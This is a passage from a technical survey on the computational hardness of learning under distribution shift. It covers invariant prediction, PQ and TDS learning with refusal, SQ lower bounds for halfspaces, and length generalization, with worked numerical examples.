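As with the stable-set problem, this is a worst-case result. It does not establish how often data from hospitals or farms have covariances like those in the proof.

### Approximate answers are also hard to find

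A developer may be satisfied with predictions that are close to the invariant ones. The relative error of such predictions is their mean squared difference from the invariant predictions, averaged over both environments, divided by the sum of the label's mean squares in the two environments. Gu and colleagues prove that if a polynomial-time algorithm could always bring this error below 1/(20d), where d is the number of variables, it could also solve 3SAT. For 64 variables, the threshold is about 0.08 per cent.

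In the proof's reduction, the coefficients of an invariant predictor are all 0 or 1. If the relative error is below 1/(20d), every estimated coefficient is within ½ of the correct one, so rounding the estimates recovers the invariant set, which gives the satisfying assignment.

A refined construction raises the threshold to about d^(−ε), for any fixed ε > 0. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 variables, this would be about one half. The construction encodes the logical formula in a block of only about d^(ε/3) variables and fills the rest with carefully chosen padding. With ε = 0.1, a block of 64 variables would require 64³⁰, or about 10⁵⁴, variables in total. The result therefore describes how difficulty grows in the limit, not at realistic sizes. Gu and colleagues leave open whether achieving a constant relative error is also NP-hard.

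In sparse regression, finding the best small set of predictors is also NP-hard, but a convex method called the lasso still gives useful predictions. Its prediction error generally shrinks like 1/√n with n examples, compared with 1/n for the best possible method. In invariant prediction, unless P equals NP, the worst-case error of any polynomial-time algorithm can stay above the threshold for a given number of variables, however much data it receives.

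### A worked example with four variables

Gu and colleagues illustrate the problem with four inputs. The label is Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + noise, so X₁ and X₂ are its causes and X₄ is irrelevant. X₃ is an effect of the label, equal to (Y/√3 + noise)/√5 in the first environment and (Y + noise)/√5 in the second. X₁, X₂, X₄ and the noise terms are all independent and have variance 1. The best coefficients for some of the 16 subsets of the inputs are as follows.

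| Variables used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X₁** | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| **X₃** | 2.58 | 1.92 | No |
| **X₁, X₂** | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | Yes |
| **X₁, X₂, X₃** | 1.5, 0.75 and 0.97 | 1, 0.5 and 1.12 | No |

Only the eight subsets without X₃, including the empty set, are invariant. The set {X₁} is invariant even without the other cause, X₂, because neither environment changes how X₁ and X₂ arise, so Patel's conditions do not hold here. Among the invariant sets, {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₄} predict best, and they give the same predictor because the coefficient on X₄ is zero.

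ERM on the pooled data uses X₃ and has coefficients of about 1.34, 0.67 and 0.93 on the first three variables. Its mean squared error is 0.79 in the first environment and 0.55 in the second, while the invariant predictor's is 1 in both. If X₃ equals (−Y + noise)/√5 in a third environment, the invariant predictor's error is still 1, but ERM's rises to 4.97. Predicting zero every time would give an error of 6.

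### Uncorrelated causes make the search easy

Regressing the label on one variable at a time solves this example without checking all 16 subsets. The coefficients for X₁, X₂ and X₄ are 2, 1 and 0 in both environments, while the coefficient for X₃ changes, so dropping X₃ and keeping the rest gives the right predictor. Gu and colleagues prove that this method works whenever the identification condition holds and the variables in the invariant set are uncorrelated with each other in every environment. With 100 variables, it takes 100 single-variable regressions per environment instead of about 10³⁰ regressions.

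The condition is hard to meet because causes often correlate. Suppose X₁ and X₂ in the example were uncorrelated in one environment but had a correlation of 0.5 in the other. The coefficient on X₁ alone would be 2 in the first environment and 2.5 in the second, where it would include part of X₂'s effect. The method would then discard a true cause. In the 3SAT construction, the inputs are uncorrelated in one environment but not in the other, so the construction does not meet the condition.

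### A penalty with an adjustable computing budget

For less extreme cases, Gu and colleagues propose a method that uses a parameter k to limit computation. For each variable j, it considers every set of at most k variables that contains j and measures how much the best predictions from each set vary between environments. The smallest variation becomes the variable's weight w(j). The method then minimises the pooled squared error plus γ × Σⱼ w(j)|βⱼ|. A variable that belongs to some invariant set of at most k variables has weight zero, so it is not penalised. Under the identification condition, misleading variables have positive weights, and a large enough γ removes them.

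The method recovers the invariant predictor if each of its variables belongs to an invariant set of size at most k. With uncorrelated causes, this condition holds for k = 1. If k is at least the size of the full invariant set, the method needs no more assumptions than EILLS. With 100 variables, the number of sets to check rises from 5,050 for k = 2 to about 79 million for k = 5 and about 19 trillion for k = 10. The nine-clause formula would need k = 10, since every invariant set there has ten variables.

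The statistical error bound is also larger than the √(d/n) bound for ordinary regression on n examples, by a factor of about √(log n + k log d). For 10,000 examples, 100 variables and k = 2, this factor is about 4.

An advantage over EILLS is that γ can take intermediate values. At γ = 0 the method is ERM, and as γ grows it gradually relies less on unstable variables. A developer who expects most cows to remain on grass can therefore keep some of the benefit of using background colour.

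Gu and colleagues tested the method with k = 2 on share prices. They trained it on two periods of 100 days to predict a company's daily return from the returns of other companies on the same day and of all companies on the day before. They measured its performance in the worst of four later periods. For American Tower, the predictor explained 13 per cent of the variance on average, while three of the four rival methods did worse than always predicting zero. The advantage was small on climate data, where the mean squared error for air temperature was 3.78, compared with 3.92 for the lasso. These tests show some robustness to real shifts but cannot show whether the method found an invariant set, because nobody knows the true one.

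### Environments that differ only by added noise

Another way to avoid the search is to restrict how environments may differ. In the additive-intervention model, the same linear equations connect the variables in every environment, and the label's noise does not change. The environments differ only in extra noise or constant shifts that act on the inputs. Wang and colleagues show that requiring equal risk across environments can then identify the causal coefficients.

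A small example of theirs has one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂ = Y + noise, with Y = X₁ + noise. The label's noise has variance 1. Let s be the variance of X₁ and of the noise in X₂, which differs between environments. A predictor with coefficients b₁ and b₂ has risk

s × [(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₂²] + (1 − b₂)².

If s is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, the risks are equal only if the expression in square brackets is zero. This requires b₂ = 0 and b₁ = 1, which gives the causal predictor.

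The general proof works the same way. The difference between two environments' risks depends only on the difference in added noise and on how far the coefficients are from the causal ones. If some weighted average of the added noise in one group of environments is strictly stronger, in every direction, than a weighted average in another group, only the causal coefficients can have equal risks in all environments. Two environments are enough if one is noisier than the other in every direction. Three environments that each add noise to a different one of three variables are not enough, but adding a fourth environment without added noise would make them sufficient.

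Wang and colleagues find these coefficients by minimising the worst risk over bounded affine combinations of the environments, as in the one-shot version of REx. This is NP-hard in general, but under their assumptions every point where the slope is nearly zero lies close to the causal coefficients, if the weights are allowed to be negative enough. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck far from those coefficients, and its running time grows polynomially with the number of variables. The hard REx instance built from a graph violates the assumptions because it relies on extra errors in the outcomes of one environment.

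This requires a strong assumption about the whole system, not just the label. If hospitals differ in which patients they scan with the portable machine, the relationship between diagnosis and machine changes, and added noise cannot represent that change. The four-variable example also violates the model, because the effect of Y on X₃ differs between environments. Gu and colleagues object that developers cannot test such assumptions in advance and may end up with a misspecified model.

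### Faster exact search

Later researchers have mostly accepted the hardness result. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) cites it and takes a probabilistic approach to invariance. According to Zhang and colleagues, the exact version of one such Bayesian method still has to go through every subset.

Zhang and colleagues keep the exact problem but try to search it more efficiently. They require both the coefficients and the risk to be the same in every environment, and they write the search as a convex mixed-integer program, with yes-or-no variables for which inputs the predictor uses. A solver first lets these variables take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is quick to solve, and its solution gives a lower bound on the best possible score. If the bound for a family of input subsets is worse than the best score found so far, the solver discards the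 whole family without checking its members. It can also stop early and report how far its solution could be from the optimum.

Requiring equal risks also helps statistically. In one of their examples, the label has variance 2, and the best coefficient on its effect X₁ is ½ in both environments, so EILLS can mistake X₁ for an invariant variable. The risks are 1 and 1.5, so requiring them to be equal rules X₁ out. The problem is still computationally hard, however, because Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even when both coefficients and risks must be equal. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, the solver's running time still rose rapidly with the number of variables, while a much faster heuristic gave essentially the same estimates without a certificate.

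## Do unlabelled test examples and the right to refuse help?

Most of the learners described so far had to answer every test input without having seen any test data. Under covariate shift, a learner can avoid many of their failures if it receives a sample of unlabelled test inputs and may refuse to answer some of them. The number of examples it needs is then polynomial in the VC dimension of its class, even if training and test inputs never overlap. However, learning with these additions still appears to be computationally harder than ordinary PAC learning, and SQ algorithms provably need more than polynomial time for some simple rules that are easy to learn without a shift.

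### Why a learner needs both additions

A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19, because none of its training scans showed any. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain that a learner sometimes has to refuse to predict because its training data may not determine the right label.

Without unlabelled test examples, a learner that can refuse to answer may still fail, even on very simple rules. Suppose the true rule assigns 1 inside an unknown interval and 0 outside it, and a million training inputs, spread evenly between 0 and 1, all have the label 0. The interval may lie in any gap between neighbouring inputs. The learner cannot refuse to answer in every gap, because it would then refuse nearly all new inputs from the training distribution. But if it answers 0 in every gap, and all the test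 inputs come from inside the interval, all its answers are wrong.

A sample of 10,000 unlabelled test inputs solves this problem. The learner refuses to answer in every gap that contains more than 100 of them and answers 0 elsewhere. Since the interval lies in a single gap, the learner makes at most 100 errors, or 1 per cent of the sample. It refuses to answer in fewer than 100 of the million gaps, so it still answers almost every new input from the training distribution.

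Test data also help against an adversary who finds one image that a detector misclassifies and submits it repeatedly. A method that uses only training data to decide what to refuse would make the same mistake every time.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call their general model PQ learning. The learner receives inputs from a distribution P, labelled by an unknown rule f from a known class, and unlabelled inputs from a distribution Q. It outputs a predictor h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to answer. For every P and Q, with probability at least 1 − δ, it must achieve

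Pr over Q [x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε and Pr over P [x is not in S] ≤ ε.

The limit on refusals applies to P because no learner can guarantee answers to most inputs from a completely unfamiliar Q. It still implies that the share of test inputs refused under Q is at most ε plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set. If ε is 0.01 and the distance between the patient distributions of two hospitals is 0.1, the learner refuses at most 11 per cent of patients at the second hospital.

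The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It uses ERM to find a rule h that fits the labelled training data.
2. It looks for another rule c in the class that agrees with h on almost all training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs it has not yet refused.
3. If it finds one, it refuses every input on which c and h disagree, and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

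In Ben-David and colleagues' example of odd and even points, the two labelling rules agree on every odd point and disagree on every even one. If the class contains only these two rules, then whichever one Rejectron picks in step 1, it finds the other in step 2 and refuses all the even points. It makes no errors and still answers every input from the training distribution.

For a class of VC dimension d and n examples of each type, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the error and refusal rates are of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better. Without a shift, the error is of order d/n. For d = 10, getting below ε = 0.01 therefore takes about 100,000 examples instead of 1,000. The interval example shows why more examples are needed. Up to 1/ε gaps can each contain a share ε of the test inputs, and with n training inputs each gap has a probability of about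 1/n under P. The learner may therefore have to refuse a share of about 1/(εn) of P, which is below ε only if n is greater than 1/ε².

These guarantees assume that the labelling rule does not change, so they do not cover a case like the portable scanner, where the same mark on an image means different things at different hospitals. They are also weaker if no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule misclassifies 1 per cent of the inputs in both distributions, it can be impossible to keep errors and refusals below about √0.01, or 10 per cent, ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method when refusals would fall mainly on one group of people, and recommend collecting more diverse training data in such cases.

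*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert's sequences of actions. The system may stop acting when its environment no longer behaves as it did in training.

### Slice-and-Dice needs only one-sided noise tolerance

The most computationally demanding part of Rejectron is the search for c. The learner can find c by running an ERM routine on an artificial data set in which training inputs keep the labels h gives them and test inputs get the opposite labels. There may be no rule in the class that fits these labels, so the routine must handle arbitrary noise, as in agnostic learning.

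Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, proved that PQ learning is equivalent to reliable learning, which only has to handle one-sided noise. A positive reliable learner receives data whose labels may not follow any rule in the class. Its predictor must almost never output 1 when the label is 0, and it may miss at most ε more of the 1s than the best rule in the class that never makes that error. A negative reliable learner does the same with the labels exchanged, and reliable learning requires both.

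Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, starts with a classifier c that has a low error on P. It then divides the inputs into those that c labels 0 and those that c labels 1, and decides within each slice what to refuse. In the slice where c outputs 0, the steps are:

1. Build an artificial data set. Half of it consists of training inputs with their true labels, which are mostly 0, and half consists of test inputs, all labelled 1.
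2. Run a positive reliable learner on this data set, and refuse every input in the slice to which the resulting rule assigns 1.
3. Repeat with the remaining test inputs. Stop when a new rule would refuse less than a share ε/2 of them, or when they make up at most a share ε of the test distribution.

The slice where c outputs 1 gets the same treatment with a negative reliable learner.

The algorithm works because the true rule f never raises a false alarm on the artificial data, where training inputs have the labels f gives them and test inputs are all labelled 1. The reliable learner must therefore find a rule that outputs 1 on almost as many of the test inputs as f does. Since c outputs 0 on the whole slice, it is wrong exactly where f outputs 1. As long as there are many such errors, each new rule refuses a noticeable share of the test inputs, so few errors can remain when the algorithm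 stops.

Each round removes at least a fraction ε/2 of the remaining test inputs, so there are at most M = (2/ε) × ln(1/ε) rounds, or about 920 for ε = 0.01. The algorithm sets the reliable learner's accuracy so that each round mistakenly refuses at most a fraction ε/M of P, for a total of at most ε over all rounds.

Kalai and Kanade use four points in the plane to show why the slices are necessary. Each rule in their example assigns 1 to one side of a line through the origin. The training inputs are u and −u, and the test inputs are u, −u, v and −v. The labels of u and −u do not determine those of v and −v, so the learner should refuse v and −v. But every line through the origin that puts v on one side puts −v on the other, so no single rule assigns 1 to both. Within a slice, only one training input has to be separated from one test input, and a line can do that.

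The equivalence also requires a reduction in the other direction, from reliable learning to PQ learning. Given any labelled data, we can treat the inputs with label 0 as the training sample and the inputs with label 1 as the unlabelled test sample. We also mix some training inputs into the test sample to ensure that the PQ learner is accurate on them too. The best rule without false alarms assigns 0 to the whole training sample, so it can serve as the true rule f. If we count each refusal as a 1, the PQ learner's output rarely assigns 1 to an input labelled 0, because it refuses few training inputs and makes few errors on them. It also makes few errors relative to f on the inputs labelled 1, so it misses hardly any more of them than f does.

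### PQ learning lies between PAC and agnostic learning

For arbitrary distributions, PAC, PQ and agnostic learning need polynomially related numbers of examples, because each number is polynomially related to the VC dimension. Their running times appear to differ more. A PQ learner is also a PAC learner, and an agnostic learner can be used to build a PQ learner. Kalai and Kanade use two concept classes as evidence that PQ learning is computationally harder than PAC learning, and that agnostic learning is harder still.

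| | PAC learning | PQ or reliable learning | Agnostic learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels the learner must handle** | Correct | One-sided noise | Arbitrary noise |
| **Parities** | Efficient | Efficient | No efficient algorithm known |
| **Conjunctions** | Efficient | Would yield a PAC learner for DNF formulas | Would yield a PAC learner for DNF formulas |

A PQ learner for parities can refuse every input that is not a sum, modulo 2, of training inputs. Suppose the training input 110 has label 1 and 011 has label 0. Their sum, 101, must then have label 1 + 0 = 1. The input 100 is not a sum of these inputs, so its label could be 0 or 1, and the learner refuses it. For inputs with n entries, at most n out of any m + 1 inputs cannot be written as sums of the others. With 100 entries and 9,999 training examples, the learner therefore refuses on average at most 1 per cent of new inputs from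 the training distribution P, and makes no errors on the rest. If one entry is always 0 in training and always 1 in testing, the learner refuses every test input. Agnostic learning of parities, by contrast, includes the noisy parity problem, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

A conjunction outputs 1 if several conditions all hold, as in "the patient smokes and has a fever". A DNF formula joins conjunctions with "or". Suppose a formula joins ten conjunctions and gives half of all patients the label 1. None of the ten outputs 1 for a patient with label 0, since the formula outputs 1 whenever any of them does, and at least one of them outputs 1 for at least a tenth of the patients with label 1. A reliable learner for conjunctions would therefore find a predictor that is right about 55 per cent of the time. Boosting, a standard technique, could combine many such weak predictors into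 an accurate one. An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would thus solve the problem of PAC learning DNF formulas, which Valiant posed in 1984 and which was still open in May 2026.

With Blum's one-way sequences, a learner trained on strings from the second half of a sequence can also refuse every string that comes before its lowest positive example. With 99 training examples, it refuses on average about 2 per cent of new strings from the training distribution. It no longer makes errors on the first half, but only because it refuses every string there without doing the hard computation.

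### TDS learning accepts or rejects the whole test set

Slice-and-Dice requires a reliable learner that works for every distribution, and even for conjunctions nobody has an efficient one. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for a model with more efficient algorithms. Their learner receives the same data as a PQ learner, but it can only reject the whole test set or accept it and output a predictor. In testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, it must meet two conditions with high probability:

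- **Soundness:** if it accepts, its predictor has an error of at most ε on the test distribution.
- **Completeness:** if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

A learner that can learn the class without a shift would meet both conditions if it rejected every shifted test set. But detecting every possible shift can require a number of samples exponential in the number of variables, so an efficient TDS learner must accept some shifted test sets and still predict well on them.

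We can build a TDS learner from any PQ learner. For example, we can reject the test set if the PQ learner refuses more than a 2ε fraction of it, and otherwise accept the test set and guess the labels of the refused inputs. The total error is then at most 3ε.

### Discrepancy distance needs few samples but much computing

A quantity called discrepancy distance shows that few samples are enough for TDS learning. For a class C, it is

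disc(P, Q) = max over f₁ and f₂ in C of |Pr over P [f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)] − Pr over Q [f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)]|.

Suppose a rule h from C has low training error and so rarely disagrees with the true rule f under P. By the definition of discrepancy, its rate of disagreement with f under Q is at most disc(P, Q) higher than under P. The learner can therefore fit h by ERM, estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs and accept if it is small. If P and Q are equal, the discrepancy is zero and the learner accepts. The number of samples needed for the estimate depends on the VC dimension of C, because the sets on which two rules disagree are not much more complex than the rules themselves.

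The estimate is hard to compute because it requires a maximum over all pairs of rules. The maximum is easy to find when the rules are thresholds on a line, because two thresholds disagree on an interval and the learner can check every interval between sample points. With 20 variables, flat boundaries can divide 1,000 points in about 7 × 10⁴¹ ways, and the learner would have to compare pairs of these divisions. Known algorithms for such rules take exponential time. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) contains the first proof that computing the discrepancy is hard in general.

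They also proposed an easier substitute, which compares the trained rule only with rules in some neighbourhood of it. A smaller neighbourhood makes the comparison easier, but it must still contain the true rule, so training must find a rule closer to the true one. For some classes, this gives learners that accept any test distribution with a few mild properties, even one far from the training distribution.

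### Without assumptions about training data, TDS learning is as hard as PQ learning

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that an efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution can be turned into an efficient PQ learner. A TDS learner can reject only the whole test set, while a PQ learner decides whether to reject each input, which seems much harder.

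If the TDS learner accepts, the PQ learner simply uses its predictor. If it rejects, it has noticed a difference between m test inputs and m training inputs. Now replace the training inputs with test inputs one at a time. At some step, the probability of acceptance must fall by at least an amount of order 1/m, so a single input in that position carries some information about which distribution it came from. The PQ learner uses this weak signal to divide the input space, runs the TDS learner again on each part, and continues until every region is of one of these types:

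- The TDS learner accepts the region, and the PQ learner uses its predictions there.
- The region contains almost only test inputs, and the PQ learner refuses them.
- The region contains almost only training inputs, and any prediction will do because few test inputs fall there.

The equivalence implies that TDS learning for arbitrary training distributions is hard even for halfspaces, because an efficient algorithm would again yield a PAC learner for DNF formulas. A halfspace adds up weighted measurements and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, as many medical risk scores do.

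Klivans and Patel's team also showed that a learner can avoid this hardness if it can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. It can then PQ-learn halfspaces efficiently for every P and Q, because the labels reveal the weights directly, even when random training examples would not. Such queries did not help with Blum's one-way sequences, because the learner cannot construct the strings it would need to query.

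### Efficient tests for Gaussian training data

The other way to avoid the hardness is to assume a known training distribution and leave the test distribution unrestricted. In the standard case, the training distribution is the standard Gaussian, in which the d measurements are independent and each is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

A halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin gives each label to half of the training inputs. The learner can therefore estimate the direction of the boundary accurately, and only the labels of inputs close to the boundary remain uncertain. It counts the test inputs in that region and rejects the test set if there are too many. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan show that this takes time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

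For other classes, the learner uses moment matching. It compares averages of products of up to k measurements between the test data and the training distribution, and rejects if any differ noticeably. With d measurements per input, there are about dᵏ such averages. The method works if every rule in the class lies between two polynomials of degree k at every input, and the average squared difference between the polynomials is small on training data. The polynomials then also bound the rule on the test data, and the matching moments ensure that the difference between them stays small there.

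General halfspaces, whose boundary may lie anywhere, require both methods. If both labels occur in the training data, the learner estimates the boundary and counts the test inputs whose labels are uncertain. If only one label occurs, the boundary must be far from the center of the training data, and the learner uses moments of degree O(log(1/ε)) to check that few test inputs can lie beyond it. The total running time is d^O(log(1/ε)).

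### A hidden direction makes general halfspaces harder

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, prove that no SQ algorithm can do much better on general halfspaces. They show that a TDS learner could solve a detection problem that is hard for SQ algorithms:

1. The training inputs are Gaussian and all have the label −1. They fit every halfspace whose positive side lies far enough out. With a million training inputs, for instance, a positive side that starts 5.6 standard deviations from the centre contains none of them with a probability of 99 per cent. The labels therefore say nothing about the direction in which it lies.
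2. The test inputs either follow the same Gaussian distribution or place a share of at least 10ε on the positive side of the hidden halfspace. The problem is to determine which.
3. If the TDS learner rejects, completeness implies that the test inputs are not Gaussian.
4. If it accepts, a single query for how often its predictor outputs +1 gives the answer. The predictor may be wrong on at most a share ε, so the frequency is at most about ε in the Gaussian case and at least 9ε otherwise.

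Detection is hard because the test distribution can look Gaussian in every direction except the hidden one, and can match the Gaussian's low moments even there. With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, we can place one test input in a thousand 5.6 standard deviations out and adjust the others so that the first four moments along this direction stay the same. The sixth moment must change, because the outliers alone contribute about 31 to it and the Gaussian value is 15. A learner could detect the outliers by checking all 8,008 products of up to six of the ten measurements.

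The computation needed rises quickly with the dimension. Take d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁸, and suppose a trillion training inputs all have the label −1. One test input in ten million can then lie 7.65 standard deviations from the mean along a hidden direction while the first ten moments in that direction still match those of the training distribution. At least one moment up to the twelfth must differ, but checking all moments up to that order involves about 4 × 10¹⁵ products of the 100 measurements, each with up to twelve factors.

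The theorem covers all SQ algorithms, not only those that check moments. Any such algorithm needs either 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or a tolerance as small as d^(−Ω(log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε))). Together with the earlier algorithm, this lower bound gives a complexity of d^Θ̃(log(1/ε)), where the tilde hides the factor of log log(1/ε). Like other SQ lower bounds, it does not rule out a faster algorithm that uses individual examples.

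The lower bound applies only when the number of measurements, d, is at most of order ε^(−1/4), where ε is the required error. For an error of 1 per cent, that is about three measurements, so the theorem does not show that a risk score with 100 measurements is hard to certify to within 1 per cent. At any fixed error, the known algorithm is polynomial in d, though the exponent may be too large for practical use.

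Ordinary PAC learning does not have this difficulty. If every training label is −1, a learner that always predicts −1 will almost always be right on new inputs from the same distribution, without finding the hidden direction. The table below compares the two models for Gaussian training data with correct labels. Here, a class is balanced if each label makes up at least a fraction ε of the training labels.

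| Rule | PAC learning | TDS learning with SQ algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| **One halfspace through the origin** | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| **One general halfspace** | Polynomial | d^Θ̃(log(1/ε)) |
| **Two halfspaces through the origin that must both hold** | Polynomial | More than polynomial |
| **The same, if balanced** | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| **Two general halfspaces that must both hold, even if balanced** | Polynomial | At least d^Ω̃(log(1/ε)) |

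Two halfspaces through the origin are hard when they point in almost opposite directions. Both conditions then hold only in a very thin wedge, which training inputs almost never reach but where many test inputs may lie. A balanced mix of labels rules out this case. It does not help with two general halfspaces, because one can balance the labels while the other has a boundary so far from the centre that training inputs rarely reach it.

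### Tolerating small shifts

Moment matching can reject test sets for trivial reasons. The fourth moment of a standard Gaussian is 3. If one test patient in a million has a measurement 100 standard deviations from the mean, that patient alone adds about 100 to the test set's fourth moment, and the learner would reject every patient.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) solves this by removing outliers. The algorithm looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average square is much higher on the test data than on the training data. When it finds one, almost all test inputs where the square exceeds a suitable threshold must be outliers, so it refuses inputs in that region and repeats the search. The resulting TDS learners accept any test distribution whose total variation distance from the training distribution is below a limit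 of order ε.

The refused regions also give a PQ learner. For general halfspaces with Gaussian training data and correct labels, it runs in time d^O(log(1/ε)), the same as TDS learning. Previous PQ algorithms for this case took time exponential in a power of d.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to DNF formulas. If the training inputs are uniformly distributed over all combinations of yes-or-no entries, its algorithm PQ-learns formulas of size s in time d^O(log² s) for any constant error. The previous bound was about d^√s. For s equal to a million, the exponents are about 190 and 1,000 if we use natural logarithms and ignore constants, so the improvement is theoretical and the algorithm is still impractical. The new bound essentially matches what is known for PAC learning under the same distribution.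 DNF formulas are therefore much easier to PQ-learn from this one training distribution than even conjunctions are from arbitrary ones.

The improvement comes from requiring only that the average difference between the upper and lower polynomials be small, not the average squared difference. The algorithm also compares test and training data separately on inputs the trained predictor labels 1 and those it labels 0. It cannot require the averages to match, because they can differ even when the test inputs are familiar and there is no reason to refuse them. For example, if training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the predictor assigns 1 to positive inputs, its average output is ½ in training and 1 in testing. The algorithm therefore requires only that the test averages of non-negative polynomials be at most a fixed multiple of their training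 averages, and it refuses the regions responsible for any excess.

### Neural networks

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, gave the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks. The labels are numbers rather than classes, and error is measured as root mean squared error. If the training inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, the algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units runs in time polynomial in the input dimension, the size of the labels and 1/ε.

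For a single ReLU unit, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, the running time contains a factor of 2^O(1/ε). Ignoring the constant in the exponent, this factor is about 1,000 for an error ε of 0.1 and about 10³⁰ for an error of 0.01. For deeper networks with general activation functions, the running time also grows exponentially with the number of units in the first hidden layer. These match the best known running times for learning the same networks without a shift, so certification does not add much running time in these cases.

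The algorithm uses a kernel method, which represents each input by its similarity to sampled training and test inputs. It then checks whether the variances and covariances of these similarities are close in the training and test distributions. Using similarities avoids listing all products of the original measurements.

The networks' outputs change at a limited rate, whereas a halfspace jumps from one label to the other at its boundary, so these results need weaker assumptions about the training distribution than the earlier ones for halfspaces. But the theorems for the ball still require that polynomials of the training inputs rarely take extreme values, that the network's parameters are bounded by constants, and that the labels are bounded in both training and testing. The theorems are evidence that certification can be efficient for some small networks, but they do not cover the large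 networks that developers deploy.

### Label noise raises the cost further

When no rule is perfect, the usual benchmark is λ, the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single rule in the class achieves. Every learner's error must depend on λ, because the learner has no test labels. Standard TDS guarantees allow an error of λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class. Without a shift, λ is twice opt, so if the best rule has an error of 5 per cent, these guarantees allow 15 per cent plus ε, while agnostic learning allows only 5 per cent plus ε.

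Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, replaces this guarantee with a stronger one. For every rule f in the class, the predictor h must satisfy

Pr over test inputs [h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ (training error of f) + ε.

Let f be the rule that achieves λ. The test error of h is at most the test error of f plus the share of test inputs on which h and f disagree. By the new condition, this sum is at most the test error of f plus its training error plus ε, which is λ + ε. The bound no longer includes the extra opt, and the condition involves no test labels.

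An efficient learner with this guarantee would also yield an efficient agnostic learner for the same training distribution, so lower bounds for agnostic learning also apply to this learner. For halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, SQ algorithms need time d^Ω(1/ε), and the best known algorithm takes d^Õ(1/ε²). This lower bound holds when ε is larger than a small negative power of d, so, unlike the 2024 bound for correct labels, it covers moderate errors in high dimensions. For an error of 0.1, the exponent in the lower bound is of order 10.

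Stavropoulos also shows that the statistical obstacle can return when the training distribution is known. The number of examples needed for TDS learning then depends, up to polynomial factors, on the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its rules can fit random labels. Agnostic learning for the same training distribution can need far fewer examples, because the learner may ignore regions that are rare in training, whereas in TDS learning the test inputs may all come from such a region. Monotone functions, in which changing an entry from "no" to "yes" never changes the label from 1 to 0, are an extreme case. For uniform training inputs and a fixed error, ordinary learners need about 2^√d time, whereas Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved that every TDS learner needs 2^Ω(d) time.

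## How hard is it to extrapolate from short inputs to long ones?

A TDS learner needs test inputs to tell whether its training data cover them. When inputs vary in length, the boundary is explicit, because if the longest training string has length N, every longer string requires extrapolation. Researchers can therefore ask how large N must be for a learner to be right at every length. For some kinds of rule the answer is a simple formula, while for others a finite answer exists but no algorithm can compute even an upper bound on it.

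### Length complexity

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies learners that receive the correct label for every string of 0s and 1s up to length N. A string might be a patient's record, with a 1 for each visit with a positive test and a 0 for each visit with a negative one. The learner must output a program that correctly labels strings of every length.

How long a learner's training inputs must be depends on how complex the true rule is. In the standard case, a rule's complexity is the size of the smallest program that computes it, so only finitely many rules have complexity at most c. The length complexity for c is the smallest n such that any two different rules of complexity at most c disagree on some string of length at most n.

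If the training strings are all shorter than n, two of these rules can produce the same training data, and any learner will be wrong about one of them. With all strings up to length n, the minimum-complexity interpolator, which outputs the simplest program that fits every training example exactly, always succeeds. Any wrong rule that is no more complex than the true one disagrees with it on some training string, so the learner rules it out.

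Gold proved in 1967 that a learner of this kind eventually finds the right rule in any class whose programs it can list, provided those programs always halt. But the learner may first need to see strings far longer than anyone could collect, in which case a developer would observe only failure.

### Two automata that agree up to length three

A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. Its complexity is its number of states.

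Suppose a clinic uses the number of visits a patient has made so far to decide whether they need a scan. Under one rule, patients need a scan after their first visit and after every third visit from then on. Under another, they need one only after their first visit.

| Visits so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Every third visit** | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
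| **First visit only** | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |

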